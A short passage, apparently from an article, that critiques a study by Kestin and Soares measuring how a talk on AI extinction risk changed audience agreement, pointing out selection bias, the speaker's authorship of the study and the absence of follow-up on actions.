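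An hour of argument can therefore change some people's minds, at least in the short term. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Soares, who gave it, also co-wrote the study. Before the talk, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which left little room for an increase; afterwards, 96 per cent agreed. In a national poll in July 2023, 70 per cent of American voters had agreed with the same statement. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anyone planned to write to a representative, join a group or change their vote, and they did not follow up to find out who had.
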